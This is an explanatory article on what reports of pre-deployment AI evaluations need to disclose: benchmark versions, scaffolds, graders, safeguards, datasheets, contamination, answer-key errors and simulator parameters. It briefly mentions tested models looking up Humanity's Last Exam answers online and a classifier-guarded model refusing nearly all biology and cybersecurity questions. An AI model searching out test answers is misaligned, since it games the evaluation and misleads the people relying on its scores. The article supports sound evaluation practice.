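# Reporting standards for pre-deployment AI evaluation environments and datasets

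## What a report of a pre-deployment evaluation has to tell its reader

Before a company releases an AI system, it tests the system on sets of exam-style questions, in simulators, and in software environments where the system can run commands or search the web. The evaluation environment is everything the system interacts with during a test: the data, any simulator, the tools, any simulated people, and the computing setup. The developer then publishes some of the results in a model report, also called a "model card" or "system card". Most people outside the company cannot repeat the tests, so they have to judge what the results mean from the report. A reporting standard is an agreed list of what the report must state so that readers can interpret the results.

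A result from June 2026 shows how much a score can depend on the details of an evaluation. Anthropic had just released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Fable 5 is available to the public, with classifiers that screen requests for risky topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The testing company Vals AI ran the same benchmark on Fable 5 and published two scores, 93.18% and 55.56%.

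*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains the gap between the two scores. For the higher score, when the safeguards blocked a question, Vals AI sent it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and counted that model's answer. For the lower score, it counted every blocked question as a failure, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied the difference between the scores, about 38 of the 93 points, or two in every five of the correct answers credited to Fable 5.

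All three figures are correct, but a reader can learn little from them without knowing which questions the system faced, in what environment, in which version, and how the tester graded the answers.

A report has to state which questions the testers used. A static benchmark is a fixed set of items (questions or tasks) with a scoring rule, the same for every system, but testers sometimes change the set. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the original programs for those tasks scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. That seems sensible, but a score on the remaining 166 tasks isn't directly comparable with a score on all 200.

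The environment matters more when the system has to act as well as answer. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic switched to a new scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The old scaffold had 2.7 times as many timeouts as the new one at one effort setting. Even with the new scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the leaderboard's maintainer ran it and 83% when Anthropic did. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts alongside either figure, so the two-point difference could come from the machines or from chance.

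A report should state which version was tested, because developers often test something other than what they sell, sometimes for good reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that some tests of agent behaviour ran without the safeguards that customers meet, and that one used a variant with reduced safety training. Such tests are necessary for finding out what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but finding out what the product does takes a different test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November pair is again one underlying model with two levels of safeguard, so readers will still need to know which version was tested.

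A grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts. Grading a multiple-choice test takes little judgement, except when a model refuses to answer. Grading Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, takes more, and Anthropic used an older Claude model as the grader. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had the older model search the transcripts for runs in which the model being tested had looked up answers, and marked the confirmed cases wrong.

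All of these are offline evaluations, which the developer or tester runs away from real users. An online evaluation observes the system while real users rely on it. Testing before release is nearly always offline, so the reader has to infer behaviour in use from behaviour in the test. The test material may stay fixed, as in GPQA Diamond, or change over time. ArXivMath gains new problems every month from recent research papers, and Anthropic used the 71 problems from March and April 2026 to avoid contamination, which is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Test material also changes in a simulator, a program that stands in for the real setting and produces each new situation in response to the tested system's last move.

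### The demand in Reward Reports

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) draw both distinctions and add an unusually blunt demand for disclosure. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more of it. The paper proposes a new kind of document for reinforcement learning systems, and for any system that its developer keeps updating with data from its use.

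Gilbert and colleagues thought that issuing a new model card with every update would miss too much. A model card describes a model at one moment, but a deployed system changes the setting it works in and may then learn from the changed setting. In predictive policing, one of their examples, software sends more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, which can amplify the bias already in the records. A description of the model alone would not show that loop. A model card also doesn't record why the designers chose a particular learning method, or what evidence would make them reconsider. And customers often use a model through an interface that stays the same while the developer changes what is behind it.

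The Fable 5 system card illustrates the last point. Anthropic published it on 9 June 2026 and revised it two days later, after changing how one group of safeguards behaved. On 25 June it corrected the card again, because the card had described a change in one benchmark's grading that the published runs did not yet include. A dated changelog at the front of the document lists both revisions. Gilbert and colleagues regarded the changelog as the key difference between their reports and other documentation, so on this point, at least one developer's practice has moved closer to what they proposed.

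A Reward Report has six parts, covering the system's basic details, what its designers want it to optimise, the people and institutions it affects, the implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. One of the four items in the evaluation part, "evaluation environment", covers how the developer evaluates the system before deployment and, where it applies, trains it. This item should give "exhaustive details of the offline evaluation environment". For a simulator, these include a description of the underlying model, or a reference to one, and the ranges of its parameters. For a static dataset, the suggestion is to refer to a datasheet, a structured document describing the dataset's purpose, creation and contents.

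The mathematics of reinforcement learning helps explain why a simulator needs this much description. At each step *t* the environment is in a state *s*ₜ, the system takes an action *a*ₜ, and the next state follows with probability P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Nobody knows the real world's P exactly, so a simulator substitutes a model for it, and the parameters are the numbers in that model. A parameter range gives the lowest and highest values that the tester allowed for each number. The reader also needs the probability distribution, which gives how likely each value in the range was. A system can do very well under one P and badly under another, so without the model and the ranges the reader can't tell what conditions a score applies to. A static benchmark is the simple case in which the test stops after one step and no next state matters, so a good description of the items covers most of what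 its environment contains.

A report should also state whether the system trained in the simulator used to test it. If it did, it may have scored well by exploiting the simulator's quirks, and a reader who does not know about the overlap will think too highly of the score.

The other three items depend on this one, the description of the environment. "Offline evaluations" covers the results and, where it applies, a comparison with how the system would have behaved had the designers specified its states, observations or actions differently. "Evaluation validity" covers how far those results justify conclusions about the deployed system, and whether anything unexpected has happened since release. "Performance standards" covers the level of performance and safety the system has to reach, who set that level, and how the developer verified it. Together they make up an argument that the system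 behaved a certain way in the test setting, that this setting resembles the real one closely enough, and that the result meets the standard. Without the description of the environment, an outsider can still read the results and the standard but can't check the resemblance, which is usually the weakest step in the argument.

The demand is only a few sentences long, its list for simulators ends in "etc.", and the paper does not define how much detail counts as exhaustive. Its worked examples, which include a chatbot and a traffic-control system, show that someone can fill in the form, but not whether readers then judge systems better.

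Reward Reports followed two related proposals: datasheets for datasets, from Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Gilbert and colleagues refer developers to both for the static parts of an evaluation. In 2025, new proposals focused on how evaluations are reported. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the checklist and found many of the details on it only patchily reported. *EvalCards* (2025) began with a review of the literature on what evaluation reports leave out and how that affects the people who use them. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is the latest proposal.

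### Good reports and good tests

A reporting standard assesses the report, not the quality of the test, a limit that McCaslin and colleagues state for their own standard. A test can be well reported and still be of little use. Anthropic reports the number of questions in GPQA Diamond, their format and the number of trials, but it considers the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores are now so close to the top that they hardly separate one model from another, and it plans to stop reporting it. Improving a test can also make its results harder for outsiders to interpret. In an example that McCaslin and colleagues discuss, OpenAI took a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols and made the questions open-ended, so that the test would be harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but outsiders cannot interpret the score by reading the original benchmark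 and must rely on OpenAI to document what it changed.

A full report is useful even when the test it describes is poor, because it lets a reader find the test's weaknesses. With a thin report, a reader can't tell a strong test from a weak one. Reporting checklists are better at preventing omissions than deceit. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions testing for its diesel cars as a warning of what can happen without strong norms of transparency, but a checklist would probably have done little against that fraud, since a company willing to rig a test can also fill in a checklist falsely.

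### The readers and their needs

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), treats policymakers, regulators, companies and individual consumers as readers of evaluation reports. It asks evaluators to state, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest.

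Outside assessors are people who judge a developer's evaluation but aren't employed by the developer. They include government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which run their own tests and need enough detail to repeat the developer's test or work out why their results differ. Regulators check the release decision, so they need to know what result would have stopped the release and who chose that threshold. Auditors compare the record with what happened. *Evaluation Cards* includes two questions that are especially relevant to them: whether the reported results came from a version other than the released one, and whether the developer ran evaluations on earlier versions that it never reported.

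Deployers, the companies that build products on a model, mostly want to know what they will get. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. For a firm writing biology software, the 55.56% is a better guide than the 94.1%, unless it is content to have another model answer.

Researchers want to compare systems, and for that they need the uncertainty as well as the score. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range in which its score on similar questions could plausibly lie, runs from 74% to 89%. Those figures match Wilson's formula,

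(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *p* = 0.83, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96. For a rival with 87 correct answers the same formula gives about 79% to 92%. The intervals overlap heavily, and ISED concludes that there may be no statistical reason to call the rival better. That is right as far as the totals go. But if both models answered the same 100 questions, a researcher who could see the answers item by item could count the questions on which only one of them succeeded. This is often a sharper comparison, and a report that gives only totals rules it out.

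### What reporting standards did in medicine

Medicine has had a reporting standard for clinical trials since 1996, when CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, appeared in response to concern about how badly researchers reported randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the current version, a checklist of 30 items with a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. They surveyed 317 people and convened 30 experts to decide on its content. Their paper opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". Like McCaslin and colleagues, who cite CONSORT as a precedent, they warn that the checklist should not be used to rate the quality of a study.

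The evidence that CONSORT improved reporting is encouraging but fairly weak. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviews 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were significant at the 1% level. Papers in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain adequately how investigators concealed upcoming treatment assignments, but no more likely to give precise details of the treatment itself (ratio 1.0, 99% interval 0.95 to 1.05). Treatment details are perhaps the closest medical counterpart to a description of the evaluation environment, so the null result is a little discouraging.

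None of those evaluations was a randomised experiment, and more careful journals may have been more likely to endorse the checklist. Three members of the review team also led the development of CONSORT. Turner and colleagues judged reporting still inadequate in the endorsing journals, and had too little information to tell whether editors enforced the checklist. A later survey of trials on one type of dietary fibre, *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*, found that reporting from 2010 onwards was clearly better on 15 of 36 items and similar on the rest, but some of the improvement could reflect the passage of time. A checklist therefore probably improves reporting moderately, and more on some items than on others.

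AI developers also have no equivalent of the medical journal editor, who can hold back a paper until its authors complete the checklist. A developer writes its own report, decides when it is finished, and publishes it, typically on what McCaslin and colleagues call "aggressive commercial schedules".

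## Describing a static benchmark dataset

The usual document for describing a static benchmark is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a list of questions in seven groups, worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. It can describe any dataset, whether used for training or testing.

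Readers depend more on the description of a test set than on that of a training set. If a training set is poor, the model will probably do badly on some test and someone will notice, but there is no similar check on a test set.

### The seven groups of questions, applied to a test set

The motivation questions cover why the creators made the dataset, who they are and who paid. For training data, a purpose such as "to improve translation from Welsh" is enough. The creators of a test also have to state which ability they want to measure and why success on these items is evidence of it. Otherwise, readers will assume that the benchmark measures whatever its name suggests. Funding also matters more for a test than for training data, because a company that pays for a benchmark may see the items early or influence which ones are kept, and then publish its own score on them.

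Composition covers what the items are, how many there are, whether they are a sample from something larger, and what errors the creators know of. A score on unrepresentative questions applies only to those questions, whereas a developer can train on unrepresentative text and still get a good model. Gebru and colleagues also ask whether the dataset makes relationships between items explicit, because those relationships affect the margin of error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark of 544 simple prompts in families of four, each built from one seed prompt. If a model that fails one prompt tends to fail the others in the family, the 544 prompts carry less information than 544 unrelated ones. The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the family size and ρ is the correlation between results within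 a family. With *m* = 4 and an invented ρ of 0.5, the 544 prompts carry about as much information as 218 independent ones.

In the collection section, the creators explain how they obtained the items, over what period, who did the work and for what pay. Gebru and colleagues distinguish the period of collection from the period in which the material was created. Both dates are useful for a test, because the answer to a question written in 2026 about a proof from 2015 may be in every model's training data. The section's questions about consent matter less for a benchmark made of exam questions than for a dataset that uses photographs of faces or patients' medical records.

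Preprocessing means cleaning, labelling and removing items. In a test set, each removal changes what the score measures. Creators who want a hard benchmark often discard every question that current models answer correctly. This generally raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, and readers can only spot the problem if they know the procedure. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, that models get 80% of the sound questions right, and that they never give the key's wrong answers. The filter then keeps all of the faulty questions and a fifth of the sound ones, so the faulty share rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%. Gebru and colleagues ask whether the creators saved the raw data. For a test set, that includes the discarded questions, which an outsider would need to check the filter.

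Creators list the tasks the dataset has been used for, others it could be used for, and any it should not be used for. For a test set, the obvious prohibited use is training. Creators should also warn against conclusions that the score can't support. For instance, a high score on written questions about laboratory work isn't enough to show that a model can guide someone through the work.

Distribution covers who gets the data, when, how and under what licence. Wide circulation makes a training set more useful but makes a test set less reliable over time, because any public copy may end up in the next model's training data. Many creators therefore publish some items and hold back the rest. Kelly and colleagues released about 20% of their prompts, stratified so that the public part has a similar mix to the whole. If a report gives the size of each part and explains how the creators divided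 the items, readers can compare a model's scores on the two parts. A model that scores much higher on the public part may well have been trained on it.

The maintenance questions cover errata, updates and old versions. Correcting errors improves both training sets and test sets, but after a test set is corrected, new scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Its creators therefore need to number the versions, keep the old ones available and list the items that changed. Gebru and colleagues recommend issuing an updated datasheet with each new version of the data; they did not design the datasheet itself to track versions.

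### What a test set needs besides

Gebru and colleagues didn't intend their list to be complete, and it omits some details that matter for a benchmark. One is the answer format, which determines the score a model would get by guessing. Blind guessing scores 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions and close to zero on open ones, so a score of 40% means something different in each case.

A test's creators should report both the number of items and the margin of error it implies. For a score near 50% on *n* independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly 98/√*n* percentage points. That is about 7 points for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 2 points for a set of 2,500.

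A description should also state the languages of the items and who translated them, if anyone did. Gebru and colleagues mention a proposal by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman to record the native language of the people who label language data. Recording the native language of a test's question writers would also help, since someone writing in a second language may miss an ambiguity.

The entry on the answer key should be the most detailed. It should state who wrote each answer, whether a second expert answered the question without seeing the first answer, how often the two disagreed, and how the creators handled disagreements. The creators should then estimate the error rate that remains. If a share *e* of the key's answers are wrong, the errors fall evenly across the questions, and the model never reproduces a wrong answer from the key, a model with true accuracy *a* scores *a*(1 − *e*).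 With *e* = 0.1, a perfect model scores 90%, and two models with true accuracies of 92% and 96% score about 83% and 86%. A score above 1 − *e* is suspicious because the model must have given some of the key's wrong answers, whether by luck, by making the same mistake as the question's author, or by having seen the key.

A useful entry on contamination states where the items have appeared, since when, and what the creators did to keep them out of training data. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, recommends encrypting the items or attaching a globally unique identifier so that developers can find and exclude any file containing it. It also recommends including a task that helps detect whether a model has trained on the test. The identifier works only if developers look for it, and none of these steps helps with a question whose source was already on the web.

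### Cards, quality criteria and machine-readable files

Several later formats fill some of these gaps. A benchmark card documents a benchmark's construction, provenance, scoring, splits and limitations independently of any model. Auto-BenchmarkCards is a tool that gathers this information from data repositories and publications, uses a language model to assemble it into a card, and checks the card for factual consistency. *Evaluation Cards* builds on these cards and adds a fixed way of identifying what a score refers to, from the family of benchmarks down to the split and the metric. Its example traces a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" to accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

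In 2024 Reuel and colleagues graded 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. They derived the criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. At least two team members reviewed each benchmark independently and then agreed on the scores. A benchmark got 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise.

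The 24 benchmarks averaged 10.7 on design and 10.1 on documentation, but only 6.1 on implementation, where an average of 10 counted as reasonably good. Seventeen had no easy script for replicating the original results, and for 14 the creators had neither repeated their runs nor reported any statistical uncertainty. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects whose results developers widely reported at the time, scored lowest, at 5.5. GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA Diamond comes, scored 11.0.

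These grades are rough. All criteria have equal weight, so listing a contact person counts as much as involving domain experts, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark creators could raise their grades by meeting the easy criteria. The grades also do not establish whether a benchmark measures its intended ability, since judging that would require specialists in each field.

The comparison between MMLU and GPQA is now mostly of historical interest, since leading models passed 90% on MMLU some time ago and Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated. The framework has also become harder to apply. Reuel and colleagues designed it for public benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that 60% of its Intelligence Index, a composite score for comparing models, is now based on private test sets or held-out answers. Outsiders can't inspect those items, so they depend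 even more on the benchmark's description.

BetterBench found that almost none of the 24 benchmarks it assessed came with standardised metadata, though practice has since moved towards providing it. The common format is Croissant, a machine-readable description of a dataset and its structure, maintained by the engineering consortium MLCommons. When *Croissant* (2024) introduced the format, repositories holding hundreds of thousands of datasets already supported it. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines version 1.1.

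NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a Croissant metadata file with every dataset submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets track. As Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, the file must now also cover matters such as limitations, potential biases and intended use. They provide software that checks whether the file is complete and correctly formatted, but reviewers must still judge whether the entries are true.

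An ordinary Croissant file describes the data but not how to run a test with it. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) extends the format to evaluations, adding fields for the input data, the output, the model or code, the computing environment and the metrics. It describes the problem and each attempt at it in separate files. For MMLU, the problem file identifies the dataset, requires each output to be a letter from A to D, and specifies accuracy as the metric. A tester then writes a second file that links to the first and adds the model and its scores, and software can check that the two files match.

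Benjelloun and colleagues had an AI agent write such files for five recent benchmark papers. On average the files covered 97.4% of the required fields; the agent missed three settings in one paper. A coding agent then rebuilt one evaluation from each paper, with up to three prompts from a human. It implemented 97.1% of the metrics correctly from the files and 90% from the papers. Benjelloun and colleagues claim only that the approach is feasible, and the experiment shows that it is. It does not show that the files work better than papers, because the whole difference came from a single benchmark on brain scans.

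Gebru and colleagues did not want creators to automate datasheets, because answering the questions was supposed to make them think about their choices while they could still change them. The practical case for automation is that people find the forms tedious. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz et al., 2026) describes filling in Croissant fields as still labour-intensive, and provides 602 annotated papers for measuring how well AI systems can extract the information. But a system can only extract what somebody wrote down, so it cannot recover an answer key's error rate from the paper if nobody estimated it.

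### A datasheet for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has enough public documentation to fill in a short datasheet. The entries below draw on the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), descriptions from the research group Epoch AI and from Scale AI (one of the exam's two creators), and *Humanity's-Last-Exam*, part of the documentation for the testing tool EvalScope.

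| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To separate leading models after they passed 90% on tests such as MMLU |
| Creators and incentives | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI; contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool |
| Items | 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, 41% of them in mathematics |
| Answer format | 24% multiple choice, the rest short answers; 14% of questions need an image |
| Sourcing | Nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions in 50 countries |
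| Selection | Leading models had to fail a question before it went to expert reviewers |
| Answer key | Contributors wrote the answers and expert reviewers checked the submissions |
| Splits | 2,500 public questions and a private held-out set for detecting overfitting |
| Versions | 3,000 questions in January 2025, then 2,500; HLE-Diamond, with 1,000, in 2026 |

The exam's questions were selected with the filter discussed above, so an unusually high share of wrong answers in its answer key would not be surprising. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to EvalScope, biology and medicine make up 11% of the exam and chemistry 7%. If the same rate applied to all questions in those subjects and every other answer were right, about 5% of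 the whole exam's answers would be wrong. The other subjects went through the same filter, so the true figure is probably higher.

The exam has also kept its name while its questions changed. An early version of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes 3,000 questions. According to Scale AI, the organisers of the later set used models with web search to flag potentially searchable questions, checked these by hand, removed those that a search easily turned up, and replaced some of them from a backup pool. *Nature* published the paper in January 2026 under a new title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Anyone comparing an early score with a later one therefore needs to know which set each refers to.

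HLE-Diamond, the refined version, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies one run per question, no tools, and a language model to check each answer against the key.

Two scores from late 2026 show why these details matter. Anthropic announced in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with tools. In October, Artificial Analysis had measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond without tools. Anyone who records both as "HLE" will put Fable 5.2 six points ahead. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap, since the 95% margins are about 1.7 points for HLE's 2,500 questions and 2.9 points for HLE-Diamond's 1,000. But the gap could come from the models, the questions, the tools or the graders. It isn't even clear whether the change of version raises or lowers scores, because removing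 questions with wrong answer keys tends to raise them and removing easy questions lowers them. A developer could clear up much of this by running one model on both versions, with and without tools, and publishing all four scores.

### A pointer in place of a description

Many reports name a dataset without describing it. In Reward Reports, for example, Gilbert and colleagues only point to the data in their entry for MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by university researchers. A pointer may be enough if it leads to one fixed, well-documented dataset, but "MovieLens" refers to a series of datasets that range from 100,000 ratings to tens of millions.

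When a recommender system is tested on the MovieLens movie ratings, the reader needs to know which release the testers used and how they split it into training and test data. If they split the ratings at random, the system may have been trained on a viewer's later ratings and tested on earlier ones, which could not happen in real use. Splitting by date avoids this. The composition section of a datasheet would also mention that the standard releases leave out people with fewer than 20 ratings, so the results are a poor guide to how well the system serves new users.

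A datasheet would still miss a feedback loop in MovieLens. People rate films they have watched, and they choose some of those films because the site recommended them, so the site's recommendations affect the data that researchers use to judge recommenders. Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports to document this kind of loop.

A machine-readable file can also point to a dataset without specifying its version. In the simplified MMLU example that Benjelloun and colleagues give, the dataset's entry consists of a name and a Hugging Face address, with no revision number. If the owners change the files at that address, the entry will stay the same.

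### How often creators fill in datasheets, and how they go stale

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023) provides the best evidence on how completely datasets are documented. The study checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories, against a list based largely on the datasheet questions. Very few had more than half of the information on the list.

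Creators mostly documented what helps people use the data. They reported past uses for 95% of the datasets and the number of items for 90%. Only 39% came with a description of sampling, cleaning or labelling, 31% with recommended splits, 19% with the period of collection, and 2% with uses to avoid. None had an erratum or information about how the owners handle older versions.

These figures probably make the documentation look somewhat worse than it was, because Rondina and colleagues read only the download pages, and a paper may have described the data more fully. The sample also wasn't limited to test sets. For benchmarks, *Evaluation Cards* reports a median completeness of 10.7% on its own list of fields.

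It is less clear why creators leave questions blank, but the form itself seems to matter. Links to papers that use the data appeared for 92% of the Hugging Face datasets, all of the UCI datasets, and none from the other two repositories. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to whether the repository's own form has a place for the information, which is a point in favour of the NeurIPS requirement. Gebru and colleagues had also noticed in trials that product teams at two large technology companies tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these formed a separate group, so the final version spreads those questions among the other groups.

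Another objection is that datasheets go out of date. Gebru and colleagues accept that data that changes very often would need different questions and a different workflow. For data that changes more slowly, creators could solve the problem by writing a new datasheet for each version, but Rondina and colleagues found no errata in their sample, which suggests that few creators return to the document.

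The datasheet for a test can also become wrong even if the data stays the same. A statement that the items have never appeared online is true only until somebody posts them, and a note that the questions are hard for current models may stay true for only a few months. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis updated its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, by removing questions that had become too easy or were in the public set and revising others that were ambiguous or wrong. A developer who relies on a datasheet in a model report should therefore give the datasheet's date and version, and check again for contamination and known errors when running the test.

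## Describing a simulator and its parameter ranges

A simulator generates its situations during the test, so a report can't list them in advance as it can the items in a static benchmark. The report has to explain how to build the simulator in enough detail that an outsider with the time and the computers could rebuild it and get roughly the same results.

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
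|---|---|
| The equations, and the exact version of the code | Printed equations can contain slips, and code changes between versions |
| The value of every fixed parameter | The same equations with other numbers describe a different world |
| The range and distribution of every parameter that varies | They decide which conditions the score averages over |
| The calibration data: where, when and how someone measured it | Numbers fitted to one road or one season may not suit another |
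| The noise: what varies at random, and by how much | A system that copes with steady conditions may fail in erratic ones |
| The random seeds and the number of runs | Others can repeat the runs and see whether the tester picked good ones |
| The starting conditions and the length of a run | The same settings can lead to different outcomes from different starts |
| What the model leaves out | The score carries no information about it |
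| Checks against reality: which quantities, under what conditions, with what error | Agreement on one quantity may not extend to others |

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws, so anyone who reuses the seed gets the same draws. The report should state the number of runs alongside the seed, because a tester could try fifty seeds and publish only the best one, and readers who reused it would get the same flattering result. When a language model plays the user in a test, the report should include much the same information, with the model's version and prompt in place of the equations.

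### Values, ranges and distributions

A traffic simulator might have a parameter for the time gap, in seconds, that drivers keep to the car in front. If every run uses the same gap, the score applies only to that gap. If the gap varies between runs, say from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds, the report has to give the distribution as well as the range, because the range alone doesn't show whether most runs were near one end.

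When parameters vary from run to run, the pass rate is an average:

pass rate = ∫ *q*(θ) *p*(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for the settings of one run, *q*(θ) for the probability that the system passes at those settings, and *p*(θ) for the distribution from which the tester drew them. A better system raises *q*, but the tester chooses *p* and will get a higher pass rate from the same system by drawing easy settings more often. When several parameters vary, the reader needs their joint distribution, since separate ranges for speed and time gap don't show whether the fast drivers also followed closely.

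### The Project Flow entry

In an appendix, Gilbert and colleagues fill in their Reward Report form for a traffic controller trained in a simulator called Project Flow. The controller advises connected self-driving cars on speed and lane choice near an exit from State Route 24 in Oakland, California, to damp the stop-and-go waves that form there.

Gilbert and colleagues call the deployment hypothetical when they introduce the example, but the form itself includes a launch date of 1 January 2021, meetings with the state transport department every six weeks, and complaints from residents. A reader who misses the introduction could easily mistake the form for a record of real events.

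For the human drivers, the simulator uses the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set out and compared with data from German freeways. The model computes each car's acceleration from its speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car in front, and the rate Δ*v* at which it is closing that gap:

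d*v*/d*t* = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)ᵟ − (*D*/*s*)²]

*D* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

A driver on an empty road speeds up towards the desired speed *v*₀, and the exponent δ sets how sharply the acceleration falls as the driver nears that speed. The last term in the bracket makes the driver brake when the actual gap is small compared with the desired gap *D*. The other parameters are the gap *s*₀ that drivers leave in standing traffic, the time gap *T*, the maximum acceleration *a* and the comfortable braking rate *b*.

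Under "evaluation environment", Gilbert and colleagues print a version of these equations, name the parameters *s*₀, *v*₀, *T*, *a* and *b*, and state that the values match typical traffic on that stretch of road. They give no value, range or distribution for any of the five. They refer to another paper for the random noise in the drivers' acceleration. The Intelligent Driver Model does not cover how human drivers change lanes or merge, and they give no rule for either, although merging traffic causes the waves in the example.

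The form describes the controller far more exactly than the traffic. The controller's neural network has three hidden layers of 32 units, its discount factor is 0.999, and its target speed for the traffic is 25 metres per second. A reader could come close to rebuilding the controller from the form, but not the traffic it learned in.

The printed formula for the desired gap also differs from the original. It omits the minimum gap *s*₀, even though the text beneath it lists *s*₀ among the parameters, and it uses the leader's speed minus the follower's instead of the reverse. For a car at 20 m/s coming up behind one at 10 m/s, with a minimum gap of 2 m and Treiber and colleagues' values for the other parameters (*T* = 1.6 s, *a* = 0.73 m/s², *b* = 1.67 m/s²), the original formula gives a desired gap of about 125 m. The printed one gives a negative number, which it replaces with zero, so the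 driver would keep accelerating into the car ahead.

The text also contains smaller errors. It calls the gap a "time headway", although the equation requires a distance, and it gives the number of 0.2-second steps in an hour as 1,800 instead of 18,000. All of these errors are probably in the write-up and not in the simulator, which would otherwise have produced constant collisions. But without a link to the exact version of the code, anyone rebuilding the simulator from the text has to guess what was meant.

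### What one missing value does

The missing values are a bigger problem than the slips, because a knowledgeable reader can correct a formula but can't recover a number. In steady traffic nobody accelerates and nobody gains on the car in front. Setting d*v*/d*t* and Δ*v* to zero gives the gap that drivers settle into:

*s* = (*s*₀ + *vT*) / √(1 − (*v*/*v*₀)ᵟ)

Each car occupies that gap plus its own length *l*, so the flow in one lane is *v*/(*s* + *l*). For illustration, take a speed of 20 m/s, a desired speed of 30 m/s, an exponent of 4, a minimum gap of 2 m and cars 5 m long. With a time gap of 1.0 s, the drivers settle 24.6 m apart and about 2,440 vehicles an hour pass in each lane. With 1.5 s, they settle 35.7 m apart and the flow is about 1,770. Half a second in one unreported parameter removes more than a quarter of the traffic. (Leaving out the minimum gap, as the printed formula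 does, would turn the 2,440 into about 2,630.)

The time gap is also a particularly bad parameter to leave out. Treiber and colleagues used 1.6 s, a little under the 1.8 s the German authorities suggested. They reproduced the main kinds of congestion in their data, at least qualitatively, by varying only this parameter.

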